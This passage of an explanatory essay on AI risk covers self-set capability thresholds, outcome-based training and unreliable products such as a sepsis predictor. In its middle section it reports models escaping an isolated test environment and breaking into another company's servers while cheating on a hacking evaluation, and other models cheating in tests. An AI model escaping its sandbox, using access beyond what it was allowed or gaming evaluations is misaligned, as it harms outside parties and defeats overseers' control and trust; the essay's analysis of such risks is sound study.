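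These arguments require more continuing work than an inability argument does. A model that can't hack is harmless in that respect even without supervision, but monitoring has to work all the time, against attackers who look for gaps. The evidence can also change after release. On 22 September, less than three weeks after the launch, OpenAI noted in the system card that it had updated some of its alignment tests (which measure how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend) and added Astra's results on the new versions.

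The United Nations panel objects that developers set their own thresholds and that nobody outside verifies them. A company might exaggerate a model's hacking ability to impress customers or investors, but OpenAI also had a reason to avoid Astra's rating, because it brought burdensome restrictions. The panel's objection is more serious when a developer places a model just below a threshold, because outsiders then have to rely on the developer's word about what the model can't do.

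### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and got into another company's servers. Infobae reports that nobody had told them to do this. They were trying to cheat on an evaluation of hacking ability, which OpenAI was running without the usual protections.

The incident supports the second framing more than the first, because the models succeeded at something that requires considerable skill and that nobody wanted. It also undermines the 2016 panel's reason for reassurance, because the models didn't need lasting goals of their own. The goal of a high score on one evaluation was enough, so the incident isn't evidence that they had lasting goals.

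It was also a failure, because the testers had trusted the models to stay inside the test. Reinforcement learning that checks only the result makes models more reliable at tasks, but it can make them less reliable at respecting limits by rewarding forbidden shortcuts. Other findings from 2026 fit this explanation, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests and the rule-breaking in GDPx's cybersecurity trials. More skill alone won't fix this problem, and it makes each lapse more dangerous.

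The July incident can't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because OpenAI had removed the usual protections and was testing the models' ability to hack. Broader counts don't show this either. Qazinform's *AI is advancing faster than expected* reports that the AI Index recorded 362 AI-related incidents in a year, up 55% from 233, but the count includes many kinds of AI, and far more people were using AI.

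### Unreliability as the main danger

Some researchers think the attention to powerful autonomous systems distracts from the more ordinary problem that some AI products don't work. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, argued that policymakers and even critics too readily assume that AI systems work. It collected cases in which people came to harm because a product couldn't do what its seller claimed.

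A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows that a system with no goals and little autonomy can still pose a serious risk. The software company Epic developed the tool, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. When researchers at the University of Michigan checked it independently in 2021, it missed 67% of patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The danger was that doctors might take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient would not develop sepsis.

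Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University broaden this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's ability from its power, which depends on what people let it control. They argue that businesses have good reasons not to hand important decisions to unreliable systems, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons where they are too weak. They conclude that society should focus on limiting what AI controls and on recovering from accidents, as it does with other technologies.

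This argument is strong for hospitals and banks, where people decide what to connect a model to and can disconnect it. It's weaker for hacking, because an agent that can break into other systems can gain power that nobody gave it, as happened in July. It also depends on organisations knowing how reliable their agents are. Qazinform reports that the success rate of agents on real computer tasks rose from 12% to about 66%. Few people would trust an agent with the lower rate, but one with the higher rate may look good enough to leave unsupervised, even though it still fails about one task in three.

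Human supervision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, as the distracted safety driver in Arizona showed. The United Nations panel points out that having a person review every step doesn't necessarily improve the outcome. It recommends reserving people's attention for decisions that are highly uncertain, depend on context, raise ethical questions or can't yet be checked automatically.

Unreliability probably accounts for more of the harm so far, since failures like the sepsis tool's are common and documented. But a rare harm can be the greater danger if it is large enough. A thousand errors a year that cost $1,000 each add up to $1 million, while a cyberattack that would cost $10 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected annual cost of $10 million. A hospital can count its errors, but nobody can reliably estimate the chance of such an attack.
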